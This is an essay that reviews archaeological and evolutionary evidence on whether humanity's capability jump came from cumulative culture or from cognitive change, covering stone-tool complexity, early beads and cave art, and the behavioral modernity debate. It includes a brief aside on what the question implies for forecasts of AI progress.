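# Did humanity's capability jump come from cumulative culture or from cognitive change?

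## The jump to be explained and the two explanations

The human capability jump is the rise of humans from one ape among several to a species with fast-growing technology and worldwide reach. Biologists, archaeologists and psychologists disagree about its cause. Some credit a change in the brain that made individual humans better at reasoning, planning or language. Others credit cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skills that build up over generations until no single person could invent them alone. Many hold intermediate positions, and much of the argument is about which change came first and how large it had to be.

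The jump is visible in population biology as well as in machines. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, note that the shortest interval between human births is nearly half that of other apes. Humans also live in a far wider range of places than any other ape and get food in ways suited to each.

### From the first stone tools to industry

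The human and chimpanzee lines separated between 6 and 8 million years ago. Their common ancestor probably already used unmodified stones as tools, according to *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees*. Hominins, the members of the human line after that split, later began to strike sharp flakes from stone on purpose. The oldest known examples come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya, and are 3.3 million years old. Their makers had brains no bigger than those of living African apes.

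*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews what followed. A simple flake industry, the Oldowan, appears by 2.9 million years ago, and the Acheulean, with hand-axes worked on both faces, by about 1.75 million. Hominins certainly used fire by 780,000 years ago and made wooden spears by 400,000. These are minimum dates, since excavators are unlikely to find the first example of anything. Key's statistical estimate for the first flaked tools is about 3.9 million years ago.

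The hominin brain grew about fourfold over some seven million years. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives roughly 350 millilitres for the earliest hominins and an average of 1,499 for *Homo sapiens* late in the Old Stone Age. Researchers still disagree about the pattern of growth. The same paper finds long halts, whereas Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, find that brains grew within each species, and faster in the later ones. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the brains of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* in the same range, about 1,350 to 1,500 millilitres, so volume alone cannot explain anything that *Homo sapiens* did and Neanderthals did not.

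Genetic evidence places the last common ancestor of living humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans (an extinct Asian sister group of the Neanderthals) between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago, according to *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026). *Hypothesis* (Reich, 2026) uses an older range, 825,000 to 694,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* was living in Africa by about 300,000 years ago, near the start of the Middle Stone Age, an African archaeological period that ended about 40,000 years ago. The oldest fossils that specialists now assign to the species come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* describes them as having faces very similar to those of living people and brains of a modern volume, but longer, less rounded braincases.

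People left Africa several times, but most of the ancestry of everyone now living in Eurasia goes back to one small population. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* dates that population's exit to about 50,000 years ago, while *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* sets a looser limit of 75,000 years. The first paper uses a database of dated African sites to show that people had become more flexible before this successful exit, expanding into forests and deserts from 70,000 years ago.

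Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago and industry about 250 years ago. All three began in the last 4 percent of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed.

### Several rises under one name

"The jump" could mean the first toolmaking, the growth of the brain, the spread of *Homo sapiens* across the world, or the changes of the last few centuries, and there is no reason to expect one explanation to fit them all. The brain changed a great deal between the first stone flakes and the first *Homo sapiens*, so biology almost certainly contributed to that jump. The open question is how far culture was already driving the biological change. Only about ten generations separate the first factories from the present, far too few for natural selection to have substantially changed the brains of a whole species, so the cause of industrialization must lie in what people knew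 and how they organized themselves. The hard case is the period from roughly 300,000 to 50,000 years ago, when people already had brains of modern size but their great expansion across the world was still to come.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of date. People today differ from chimpanzees in both brain and culture, but from people who lived 30,000 years ago mainly in culture. Even very good evidence that culture explains the change over those 30,000 years would leave the difference from chimpanzees open, because it would not explain why chimpanzees never began accumulating culture.

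### Four terms

Social learning is learning from others by watching them, copying them or taking lessons from them, as when a child learns from her father how to tie a shoelace. A child who works out alone how to open a biscuit tin is learning individually. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* notes that most learning combines the two. A child learning to ride a bicycle, for example, watches a demonstration and then has to practise. Many animals also learn socially. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, cite meerkat pups that learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters had introduced. The habit spreads but does not develop further.

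Mesoudi and Thornton set four minimum conditions for cumulative culture: an individual or group changes a behavior, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats, producing further improvements. A family bread recipe can meet all four if a grandmother lets the dough rise for longer and gets better bread, her son learns this from her and then finds a better flour, and his children start from his version. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forward without slipping back. Richerson and Boyd note that even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of inferior designs first.

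*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* further divides cumulative culture into two kinds of advance. People may get better at using a natural phenomenon they already exploit, as when a candlemaker improves the wick, or they may bring a new phenomenon into use, as with electric light. The paper attributes the unmatched diversity of human culture to the second kind. The distinction matters for comparisons with animals because an animal tradition might improve for a time without ever bringing a new phenomenon into use.

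Transmission fidelity is how completely and accurately a skill or idea passes from one generation to the next. A photocopied recipe has higher fidelity than one a cousin half remembers over the telephone. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* observes that humans copy even actions whose purpose they cannot see, and actions that may serve no purpose at all. This habit can protect people, though it looks wasteful. Richerson and Boyd use the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it edible. A shorter treatment can leave traces of cyanide that are too small to taste but do serious harm over the years, so a cook who trusted her own judgment and cut the procedure short would notice nothing wrong for a long time.

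Behavioral modernity is a disputed set of behaviors (art, ornaments, complex tools, long-distance exchange) that archaeologists once held to mark fully modern humans. The relevant ornaments are those that, like a wedding ring, convey information about the wearer to strangers purely by convention. Planer and Pain (2024), in *Expanding the causal menu*, define the set as the cultural traits that are unique to *Homo sapiens* or much more developed in *Homo sapiens* than in Neanderthals and Denisovans.

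### The rival explanations

The cognitive explanation starts from the fact that social learning is common among animals but cumulative culture on the human scale is not. Chimpanzees live in groups, use tools and learn skills from their mothers. They have had as long as humans to build on what they know. If they have not done so, their individual minds probably lack something that human minds have. The enormous growth of the human brain fits this explanation. Planer and Pain collect the candidates researchers have proposed, including a larger working memory (the ability to hold several things in mind at once), the ability to plan actions nested within other actions, the ability to freely combine knowledge about living things with knowledge about objects, and grammar. They themselves doubt that *Homo erectus*, the species archaeologists associate with the early Acheulean, could have invented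 the bow and arrow.

On this account, culture plays a real but secondary role, storing what able minds produce. As Richerson and Boyd summarize their position, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby emphasize an "improvisational intelligence" that lets people solve new and complex problems on their own. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* extends the reasoning to farmland and cities, arguing that new mental capacities made them possible and that they therefore ultimately result from the expansion of the brain. Most versions allow for slow cognitive change, although the archaeologist Richard Klein has proposed a single mutation about 50,000 years ago.

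Defenders of the cultural explanation can grant that humans are clever, but they deny that individual cleverness is enough to explain what humans do. In a passage that Mesoudi and Thornton quote, Boyd and Richerson observe that the !Kung San in the Kalahari desert, the Inuit in the Arctic and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay all rely on the same kind of brain. The three peoples differ in their local knowledge, which no one could invent in a lifetime. Over generations, people of modest intelligence can develop techniques that no genius could invent alone, by trying things out, comparing results and keeping what works.

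The large brain then becomes partly an effect of culture. It uses a great deal of energy, and Richerson and Boyd argue that humans could not sustain it without the food that cultural tools bring in. Researchers call this kind of loop, in which cultural practices change which genes natural selection favors and those genes in turn change culture, gene-culture coevolution. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that the loop began with social life. In their account, hunter-gatherers moved often between camps and cooperated with non-relatives, and accurate copying and teaching evolved as adaptations to the resulting networks.

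The cultural explanation does not easily explain why only one lineage, and not chimpanzees, developed cumulative culture if it is so useful. Richerson and Boyd treat this as an important open question. They suggest that the increasingly variable climate of the last two and a half million years favored animals that could adapt by tradition. The cognitive explanation has a problem with timing, because brains were already of modern volume some 290,000 years before anyone farmed.

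A mixed view, meant to address both difficulties, is that a modest cognitive change allowed culture to accumulate, and culture then produced most of the rest of the jump. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes an approach in which a mind much like a chimpanzee's needed only small adjustments to social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* refers to findings that cumulative culture emerges only when individual problem-solving ability is above certain thresholds.

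A small increase in the share of knowledge that each generation passes on could leave a species with far more techniques, even if its members are no more inventive. Suppose that each generation invents ten techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If that share is 50 percent, the stock levels off at 20 techniques. At 90 percent it levels off at 100, and at 99 percent at 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores how real skills depend on one another.

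Other explanations are environmental. Planer and Pain describe the hypothesis that foragers make more specialized and reliable tools where the risk of going hungry is high. That risk could shape brains, traditions or both, so the hypothesis supplements the explanations above more than it competes with them.

### What each explanation predicts

The dates show how evidence can bear on the dispute. Planer and Pain reason that an inherited mental capacity would not appear, vanish and then reappear within 200,000 years. Population density and the risk of hunger can rise and fall within that time, and the skills that depend on them can come and go too. The table lists comparable expectations for the other kinds of evidence.

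| Evidence | Cognitive change | Cumulative culture | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | New skills follow soon after a change in the brain, and last | Skills come and go long after the brain is modern | The brain changes first; skills then build up slowly and unevenly |
| Brains | Size or organization changes at the time of the jump | No change at that time; earlier growth partly follows culture | A modest change comes before the jump |
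| Genes | Variants that affect thinking spread through humans near the time of the jump | Many variants spread in response to cultural practices | Older variants affect attention, memory and tolerance |
| Isolated groups | People keep or reinvent complex skills | Small groups lose complex skills | Groups lose skills but regain them after contact |
| Other animals | Apes do not accumulate culture, even with good teachers | Some accumulation occurs where social learning is good enough | Traditions exist but stall early |

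These are tendencies, so a determined defender of either explanation can accommodate evidence that seems to count against it. Someone who favors a cognitive cause can explain a long delay by supposing that the capacity existed but went unused. The mixed view is even harder to refute because it borrows from both explanations, and it becomes testable only when its proponents name the cognitive change and give it a date.

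### Why AI forecasters take an interest

People who forecast AI progress have taken up this question because of how language models are trained. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict human-written text, which contains a good part of what human culture has accumulated. If the human jump came mainly from that accumulation, language models have already received much of the benefit, as the AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued, and there is less reason to expect a second jump of the same kind. If it came mainly from a change in the brain, models may have absorbed the products of human thought without whatever produced them, and a fairly small design change could still bring a sudden, broad rise in ability. On the mixed view, the forecast depends on whether models already have the modest capacities that allowed culture to accumulate in humans.

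## Excavated sites: did modern behavior appear suddenly or gradually?

If a change in the brain caused the jump, new behaviors should have appeared soon afterwards and persisted. Archaeologists once thought they saw this pattern in Europe between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, at the start of the Upper Paleolithic. Excavators have since found evidence of many of the same behaviors at much older sites in Africa and Asia. Much of the debate is now about why these behaviors took so long to become permanent.

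### The human revolution

In *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (American Scientist, 2011), the archaeologist John Shea describes the European finds. At early Upper Paleolithic sites, excavators find long stone blades, carved bone tools, projectile weapons, elaborate hearths, ornaments, art and goods from far away. The inhabitants constructed buildings, stored food and held funeral rites. They specialized in hunting big game but also regularly caught fish and small animals. Their artifacts varied so much by region that an archaeologist can easily tell whether a carved bone point comes from Spain, France or Germany. Older European tools vary much less, and a skilled modern stoneworker can copy any of them within minutes.

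The contrast looked biological because archaeologists in Europe found Upper Paleolithic tools only with *Homo sapiens* fossils, and older tools with those of Neanderthals and earlier hominins. By the 1970s they were writing about an "Upper Paleolithic Revolution", and in the late 1980s a Cambridge conference titled "The Human Revolution" extended the idea to the whole world. *The revolution that wasn't* (McBrearty and Brooks, 2000) summarizes the resulting model, in which modern behavior arose suddenly, and at nearly the same time, throughout Africa, Europe and Asia because of a cognitive advance that may have involved a reorganized brain and the first language. In the best-known version, proposed by Richard Klein, a mutation caused this advance. According to *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition*, a Templeton World Charity Foundation podcast interview, books by Jared Diamond and Yuval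 Harari brought the story to a large public.

The model came to include language because of an argument about symbols. A painted bison stands for an animal, much as a word does, so people who painted bison could presumably also talk. On this reasoning, the first art gives a rough date for the first full language.

Europe is a poor place to test whether modern behavior appeared suddenly or gradually, because *Homo sapiens* arrived there from elsewhere. When one population replaces another, its whole way of life appears at once, however slowly it developed at home. An archaeologist who dug only in Mexico would find iron, horses and the alphabet all arriving in the sixteenth century, but would be wrong to infer a sudden change in the human brain. The evidence for how quickly the new behaviors developed has to come from the places the newcomers left.

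### Earlier finds in Africa

McBrearty and Brooks reported that people in Africa during the Middle Stone Age had made blades, very small stone tools and bone tools, processed pigment, traded over long distances, fished and decorated objects tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. The finds came from sites far apart in place and time, which suggested to them that Africans had developed these behaviors gradually and later carried them to other continents. They blamed the revolution model on Eurocentric bias and neglect of African sites. In their view, our species originated when the first Middle Stone Age tools appeared, 300,000 to 250,000 years ago.

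Archaeologists have since found more early examples and dated them better. The table gives a selection from *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, a review by the anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes. Ochre is an iron-rich mineral that people grind into red or yellow powder.

| Find | Region | Age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Collected pigment | South Africa | perhaps 500,000–300,000 |
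| Ochre | Kenya | 295,000 |
| Tools made of several parts, such as a stone point on a shaft | Africa | at least 280,000 |
| Ochre | Zambia | 260,000 |
| Pierced shell beads | North Africa | at least 142,000 |
| Pierced shell beads | Levant (the eastern Mediterranean) | 120,000 |
| Crystals carried to a site | South Africa | 105,000 |
| Seashells collected, but not for food | South Africa and the Levant | at least 90,000 |
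| Pierced shell beads | Southern Africa | 80,000–70,000 |

Beads are the most persuasive items here. A piece of ochre might have served as glue or insect repellent, but a string of small shells has no obvious practical use. The known North African beads are more than 60,000 years older than those from southern Africa, so people did not take up bead-making everywhere as soon as someone thought of it.

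Defenders of a late origin can accept much of this. Many of them also place the first modern behavior in Africa, about 50,000 years ago, so the dispute is more about which early finds count than about geography. According to one statement of their case, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare course handout, earlier art should count only if it comes in large numbers, with clear patterning, from deep and sealed layers. This strictness is reasonable because scratches on a single bone may be tooth marks, and a single bead may have slipped down a burrow from a younger layer. Stibbard-Hawkes mentions a carved mussel shell from Java, some 540,000 to 440,000 years old. No similar objects are known from near its time, so it would be rash to base a theory of *Homo erectus* on it.

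However, the same rule helps produce the late date it is supposed to test. If a few bands made beads for some centuries and then stopped, archaeologists would find a handful of beads at one or two sites. The rule would exclude them, and the first "credible" ornaments would date from whenever ornaments became common. The rarity of a craft reflects how many people practised it and is only weak evidence of how many could have learned it.

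### Behaviors that came, went and returned

*The revolution that still isn't* (Scerri and Will, 2023) reviews the African evidence region by region and finds that innovations appeared at different times in different regions and lasted for different lengths of time. The full set never appeared together, and Scerri and Will regard the idea of a package of modern behaviors as obsolete. They also found long periods without change and few cases in which one improvement built on another, so "gradual" is misleading if it suggests that each region steadily added to what it already had.

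Scerri and Will's explanation is mainly demographic. Africans lived in scattered populations that were only sometimes in contact, and it took many thousands of years before enough people were connected for improvements to accumulate. They think people had similar mental capacities throughout but used them differently in different circumstances. The excavations do not establish this directly, because mental capacities can't be excavated, but it is still the simplest explanation for a skill that disappears and comes back.

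Their review also fits poorly with a simple cultural explanation. By about 300,000 years ago people had brains of modern volume, and they surely learned from one another. Yet little culture seems to have accumulated for most of the next 200,000 years. A cultural explanation has to account for this delay. The usual account of it is that populations were too small or too isolated, but that claim needs separate evidence.

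Stone tools survive far better than beads, so they provide a check on the pattern. Shea looked at eastern African sites dating from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago and recorded which of five basic stone-working methods each group had used. The methods range from knocking flakes off a river pebble, through making large two-faced tools, carefully prepared cores and long blades, to making tiny geometric pieces that must have been set in handles. He found no lasting switch to new methods, which would suggest a revolution, and no steady growth in the number of methods, which would suggest gradual progress. Blades came and went, and the tiny geometric pieces occur in some of the oldest collections as well as the most recent. Shea calls the scheme crude. It records only whether people used a method, so it would miss any improvement in how well they used it.

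Dating errors complicate every claim about order. Groucutt (2026), in *Revolution, modernity, and the dispersal of Homo sapiens beyond Africa*, argues that the fossil, genetic and archaeological evidence fits together badly, partly because researchers have sampled places and periods unevenly and partly because sites of this age are hard to date. Piacente's Spanish news report on the paper, *La evolución humana no fue una revolución*, gives the example of an upper jaw from Misliya Cave in Israel. Different methods have produced different age ranges for the jaw, and part of the argument for its age rests on the surrounding sediment and tools, not the bone itself. Groucutt nonetheless regards "revolution" and "modernity" as outdated ideas that still distort research. Piacente reports that, in Groucutt's reading, shell beads, built hearths and bone tools all appear intermittently.

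Dating errors this large make it hard to tell whether a behavior really vanished and returned. If two bead sites date to 80,000 and 70,000 years ago, each give or take 10,000, they may be contemporary, with no gap between them. Other gaps may appear only because nobody has excavated the right cave. The general pattern does not depend on any one gap, though, because the record is similarly irregular in many regions and for several kinds of object. New discoveries will probably close some of the gaps, but they would have to close nearly all of them to show that modern behavior increased steadily.

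### Closer to the supposed revolution

The revolution model makes its firmest predictions about the few thousand years around the proposed revolution. *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* (Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues, 2024) tested one of these predictions in southern Jordan by measuring how many millimetres of sharp edge toolmakers got from each gram of stone, a measure that means the same thing in every period. The team measured more than 5,000 pieces in eight collections from five rock shelters, covering six cultural phases over about 50,000 years. Four of the shelters lie within two kilometres of one another and the fifth is 14 kilometres away, so all the toolmakers had access to much the same stone.

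In Jordan, the amount of cutting edge per gram of stone fell to its lowest level in the whole sequence when blades became common, the change that by convention marks the start of the Upper Paleolithic in this region. Archaeologists used to assume that blades yielded more cutting edge than the older flakes. Edge per gram rose sharply only in the next phase, when toolmakers switched to bladelets (miniature blades) and began making their ordinary flakes smaller too. That rise was larger than the next one, which came with the later hunter-gatherers of the Epipaleolithic period. The initial fall is less certain than the sharp rise that followed, because one of the two older collections does not differ significantly from the first blade-rich ones.

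Kadowaki and colleagues checked whether waste stone could explain why the early blade-makers' sites scored lower on edge per gram. Waste adds weight to a collection without adding any edge, so a site with a lot of it will look inefficient. But the early blade-makers' sites contained proportionally less waste than the bladelet-makers' sites and still scored lower. The team also warns against treating edge per gram as a measure of technological progress. A thick blade uses more stone, but its owner can resharpen it many times, which helps people who move camp often and cannot count on finding good stone.

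The result is narrow because it comes from one small area and concerns one property of tools. Kadowaki and colleagues accept that other things, including hunting gear and symbolic behavior, did differ at the conventional boundary. But the result does rule out one supposed cause of the human expansion. *Innovation in stone tool technology involved multiple stages*, a summary provided by Nagoya University, notes that the gain in efficiency came after *Homo sapiens* had begun to spread across Eurasia.

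A cave in southern Türkiye allows a different test. If tools and habits reflected the brain of the species that made them, they should change when one species replaces another at a site. *Long-term cultural continuity across the Neanderthal–modern human sequence at Üçağızlı II Cave* (Baykara, Turan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neanderthals used the cave from 77,000 to 59,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* from 59,000 to 47,000 years ago. Both species hunted in the same way and made the same general kind of tools, the Mousterian, which archaeologists in Europe associate mainly with Neanderthals. Both also brought the same kind of small seashell into the cave, though not for food.

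Until then, only *Homo sapiens* had seemed to favor the shell, *Columbella rustica*. Hunt reports in *Prehistoric cave discoveries hint at shared culture between Neanderthals and humans* that some of the shells have holes, but the excavators call them only "manuports", objects that someone carried to the site. One excavator told Hunt that the Neanderthals chose this shell although many other species were available on the coast. That makes it less likely, but still possible, that the two groups favored the same shell by coincidence.

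It is much less clear how the two species came to share these habits. Kyoto University's *A common culture of cave dwellers* (2026) quotes one of the researchers on "a deep level of cultural interaction", but Baykara told Hunt that the team cannot yet prove direct contact. Maule (2026), in *Neanderthals and modern humans may have shared culture 59,000 years ago*, notes that the two did not overlap at the site. Researchers also have only four loose teeth and part of a jaw with two more teeth to identify the occupants over a span of 30,000 years.

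Even so, the cave poses a serious problem for inferring cognitive ability directly from tools. Ludovic Slimak, who excavated the Grotte Mandrin in southern France, pointed out to Hunt the contrast between the two sites. At Mandrin, *Homo sapiens* of roughly the same date made much finer stone tools than the local Neanderthals and may have used bows. *Homo sapiens* therefore had very different toolkits at the two sites at about the same time, even though two species in Türkiye had nearly the same toolkit. Local tradition explains both facts more easily than biology does.

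Art also predates the revolution. In a cave on Muna, an island off Sulawesi in Indonesia, someone held a hand against the wall and blew pigment around it at least 67,800 years ago. Griffith University, whose researchers took part in the work, calls the stencil the oldest reliably dated cave art. Archaeology magazine's *Mark of the Human* (2026) explains that the date comes from a crust of calcium carbonate that formed over the pigment and trapped uranium, which decays into thorium at a known rate. The ratio of the two elements gives the age of the crust, and the stencil underneath must be at least as old.

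Sulawesi also has the oldest known pictures of recognizable things. *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* dates a painting of human-like figures with a pig to at least 51,200 years ago. Using a more precise version of the uranium method, the same researchers raised the minimum age of a nearby hunting scene from 43,900 years to about 50,200. For comparison, Stibbard-Hawkes dates the Venus of Hohle Fels, a celebrated ivory carving from Upper Paleolithic Germany, to about 35,000 years ago.

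The stencil is nearly 18,000 years older than the earliest date in the revolution model. It also predates the main exit from Africa, if that took place only about 50,000 years ago. Its maker may have belonged to an earlier wave of *Homo sapiens* or to another human species, or the exit may have been earlier. It is also uncertain who made the hand stencils in Spain. Some researchers date these to more than 64,800 years ago, which would mean Neanderthals made them, but others dispute the dates. A stencil is weaker evidence of symbolic thought than a painted hunt. It shows that someone deliberately made a lasting image of a hand, but the maker's reasons are unknown.

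### From objects to minds

Archaeologists can often show that a mark or a hole is deliberate by studying wear under a microscope or by making replicas. Kuipers, Zwart and Soressi (2026) point out that this does not show the mark or hole was symbolic. A person may pierce a shell to make a badge of rank or to tie it to a fishing net.

The inference from symbols to particular mental abilities is even weaker. Stibbard-Hawkes collected the inferences that researchers have drawn from ancient objects, and found that they have used beads alone as evidence for language, working memory and creative thought. These abilities need not develop together. Children's understanding of symbols, for instance, does not develop in parallel with their grammar.

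Inferring that a people lacked an ability because they left no objects showing it is even riskier. People who carved figures could presumably think symbolically, but people who left none may have had the same ability. The archaeologist Steven Mithen has still defended a version of the inference. He grants that ancient people may have made tattoos, ice carvings and sand paintings, but thinks it unlikely that they did so without also working in bone and stone.

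Stibbard-Hawkes tested this on living people, whose cognitive abilities are not in doubt. He used nearly complete records of the possessions of three African forager groups to identify which items had parts that would survive long burial. Very few did, once he excluded materials obtained by trade. The foragers own little, perhaps because they move often. The surviving items would mostly be equipment for working materials and preparing food, so an archaeologist in the distant future would find practical tools and hardly any trace of a symbolic life. The three groups also differ considerably in the materials they use, so one might look more "modern" than another even though their members are equally intelligent.

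This seriously weakens arguments based on an empty site, but it has less force against arguments based on a change in numbers. Preservation could produce such a change only if older objects were much more likely to have been lost. Some archaeologists had suggested that symbolic objects really increased slowly through the Middle Stone Age and only seem to multiply about 45,000 years ago because so many of the older ones are gone. *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago* (Kelly, Mackie and Kandel 2024) corrected the counts for this kind of loss, and the rapid increase remained.

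A simple calculation shows why their result is unsurprising. Suppose that half of all buried beads disappear every 20,000 years. Beads from 80,000 years ago would then be only a quarter as common today as beads from 40,000 years ago, even if people had made equal numbers. The effect is smaller over short periods, so beads from 45,000 years ago would be only about 19 percent more common than those from 50,000 years ago. This rate is hypothetical, but any steady rate of decay produces a smooth slope, so a steep rise within a few thousand years needs another cause.

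Stibbard-Hawkes and Kelly et al. can both be right, because they deal with different kinds of lost evidence. A correction for decay can allow for shell beads that have crumbled, but not for body paint, feathers or carved wood, which leave nothing to count in any period. Durable symbolic objects therefore probably did become more common after 45,000 years ago, but this could reflect a change of material, for example from wood to ivory, or more people making such things.

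### Whether to keep the idea of behavioral modernity

Shea would drop the concept of behavioral modernity. His main complaint is that it sorts people into two classes, modern and not modern, and so cannot be tested like an ordinary quantity. Living people sometimes knock flakes off river pebbles and leave tools indistinguishable from those of *Homo habilis*, an early hominin, so by the usual criteria they would not count as modern. Shea would instead study variability, meaning how many ways people solved the same problem and what conditions led them to choose one over another. Stoneworking varies more among recent peoples than it did in ancient eastern Africa, and since no anthropologist attributes the recent variation to differences in evolution, he sees no reason to explain the ancient variation that way. His later book, *The Unstoppable Human Species*, adds that scientists have trouble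 measuring cognitive differences even among living people.

The philosopher Andra Meneganzin thinks this goes too far. In *The Fate of Behavioral Modernity*, Meneganzin (2025) accepts that the concept needs cleaning up and perhaps a new name, but argues that the transition it was meant to explain did take place and still needs explaining.

Shea makes a persuasive case against the label "modern", which archaeologists can drop without losing any of their findings. Meneganzin is also persuasive that there was a transition, since symbolic objects still increased steeply and one human species still spread across the world while the others died out. A good explanation need not be cognitive. *Before Dispersing out of Africa, Humans Learned to Thrive in Diverse Habitats* (Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, 2025) attributes the success of later migrants out of Africa to the move into African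 forests and deserts. Earlier migrants had left no detectable trace in living people.

### What patchiness implies about a cognitive cause

The evidence counts heavily against the boldest cognitive explanation, in which one late change produced art, ornaments and better tools together. These began to appear long before the proposed change, and at different times. At Üçağızlı II, some of them were not unique to *Homo sapiens*. Beads and other crafts also came and went in a way that Planer and Pain would not expect of an inherited ability.

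The loss of crafts counts much less against an early cognitive change. It shows that a capable brain is not enough to keep a craft alive, but such a brain may still have been necessary. If the relevant abilities evolved before the earliest ochre and beads, people would have had them throughout and used them when circumstances favored it, which fits the finds. *‘Behavioral modernity’ as a process, not an event, in the human niche* places complex thought and the use of signs at 400,000 to 300,000 years ago or earlier, and in more than one human species. Too few objects of any kind survive from that time to show whether such a change happened quickly or slowly.

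Cognition could also have changed slowly during the Middle Stone Age. If people became slightly better at learning or inventing over 200,000 years, crafts would still have appeared in one place and died out in another, but more of them would have lasted over time. Larger and better-connected populations would have had the same effect without any change in the brain, so archaeologists cannot tell these two causes apart by counting beads.

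Australia is a useful but limited control because only *Homo sapiens* with fully modern abilities ever settled it. Brumm and Moore reviewed the first tens of thousands of years of settlement there and found that the early evidence for symbolic activity most resembles that of the Lower and Middle Paleolithic in Europe and Africa, while the later changes look much like the supposed revolution. Nobody proposes that the first Australians arrived without modern minds and acquired them later. Since the same sequence can occur without any change in the brain, the European sequence is poor evidence for such a change in Europe or among the recent ancestors of the people who migrated there. The case for a cognitive cause is stronger if the change happened earlier, before people began to make beads.

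## Stone tools over three million years: when knowledge began to accumulate

Chipped stone is the only record of technology that covers the whole of human evolution. It also allows fairly direct comparisons between periods. Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, note that toolmakers always used essentially the same method, knocking flakes off a stone, and needed tools for the same few jobs of cutting, scraping and piercing. If later tools took more steps to make, the extra steps probably reflect extra knowledge. Paige and Perreault used this record to estimate when tools first became too complicated for one person to invent alone.

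### Counting the steps in a recipe

Paige and Perreault listed 33 toolmaking techniques, which they call procedural units. They then read published descriptions of tools from dated sites and recorded which techniques the makers had used. The score is the number of different techniques, so a hundred blows with the same hammerstone add one point.

Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* describes a sharpened flake from Ethiopia, made 2.6 million years ago in three steps. A Levallois point, a kind of spearhead that Neanderthals often made, took many more. In the Levallois method, the toolmaker puts most of the work into the core, the block from which flakes come, so that a single blow will free a flake of a planned shape. The table illustrates how the list of techniques applies to both tools, though a real Levallois collection could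 score a little higher or lower.

| Step | Simple flake | Levallois point |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the core in the hand | yes | yes |
| Strike it with a hard hammer | yes | yes |
| Turn the core between blows | yes | yes |
| Shape the back of the core | | yes |
| Strike flakes from the rim toward the center, to dome the front | | yes |
| Strike flakes along the sides, to keep the dome | | yes |
| Strike flakes from the far end, for the same reason | | yes |
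| Trim the surface that the hammer will hit | | yes |
| Strike off a large flake that runs past the middle of the core | | yes |
| Trim the edge of the finished flake | | yes |
| **Total** | **3** | **10** |

The steps also depend on one another. A toolmaker who gets the dome wrong cannot fix the flake with a better final blow. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* bases its measure on this dependence, counting how many levels of action nest inside one another. It counts four levels for an Oldowan flake and six for a late Acheulean one, because the maker of the later flake had to prepare the striking surface first.

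### What one person could invent alone

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps in 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. Sequences from before 1.8 million years ago had two to four steps. From then until about 600,000 years ago, they had four to seven. Later sequences had five to 18, so people kept making simple tools alongside the complicated ones.

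These figures mean little without an estimate of what a person could manage with no inherited knowledge. Paige and Perreault based theirs on the tools of living primates, experiments in which untrained people tried to make stone tools, and experiments in random flaking, where a stoneworker keeps removing large flakes with no design in mind. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) puts the resulting range at one to six steps. The oldest tools fall within this range, those of the middle period overlap and slightly exceed it, and tools clearly exceed it only after 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that people probably relied on cumulative culture by then.

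The comparison probably dates the start of accumulation too late. Chimpanzees in one part of central Africa make a brush-tipped stick for catching termites, in up to six steps. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, reports that youngsters need years to learn the whole routine and that few master it. They may well be learning it from one another. If so, the six steps already include some knowledge passed down from earlier chimpanzees. The untrained volunteers also have modern human brains, so a toolmaker of two million years ago, with a much smaller brain, might have needed help to reach a level that the volunteers reached alone.

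Paige's thesis, an earlier version of the work, shows how much the conclusions depend on such choices. Paige used both step counts and the variety of tools in each collection, and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago, because by then they were making things that random flaking was unlikely to produce. Paige was less certain about when accumulation sped up. The thesis found the best support for a date within the last million years, but Paige warned that dating errors and the large number of recent sites could distort this result.

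Most of the collections in the full dataset come from the last few thousand years, which matters because the most complicated tool in a large sample will usually be more complicated than the most complicated tool in a small one. South America, West Africa and most of Asia are missing, partly because Paige and Perreault needed very detailed descriptions and had trouble with some languages. Archaeologists also tend to write up the finest tools at a site and neglect the plain ones. Better sampling might therefore turn up longer recipes from before 600,000 years ago, which would move the date back.

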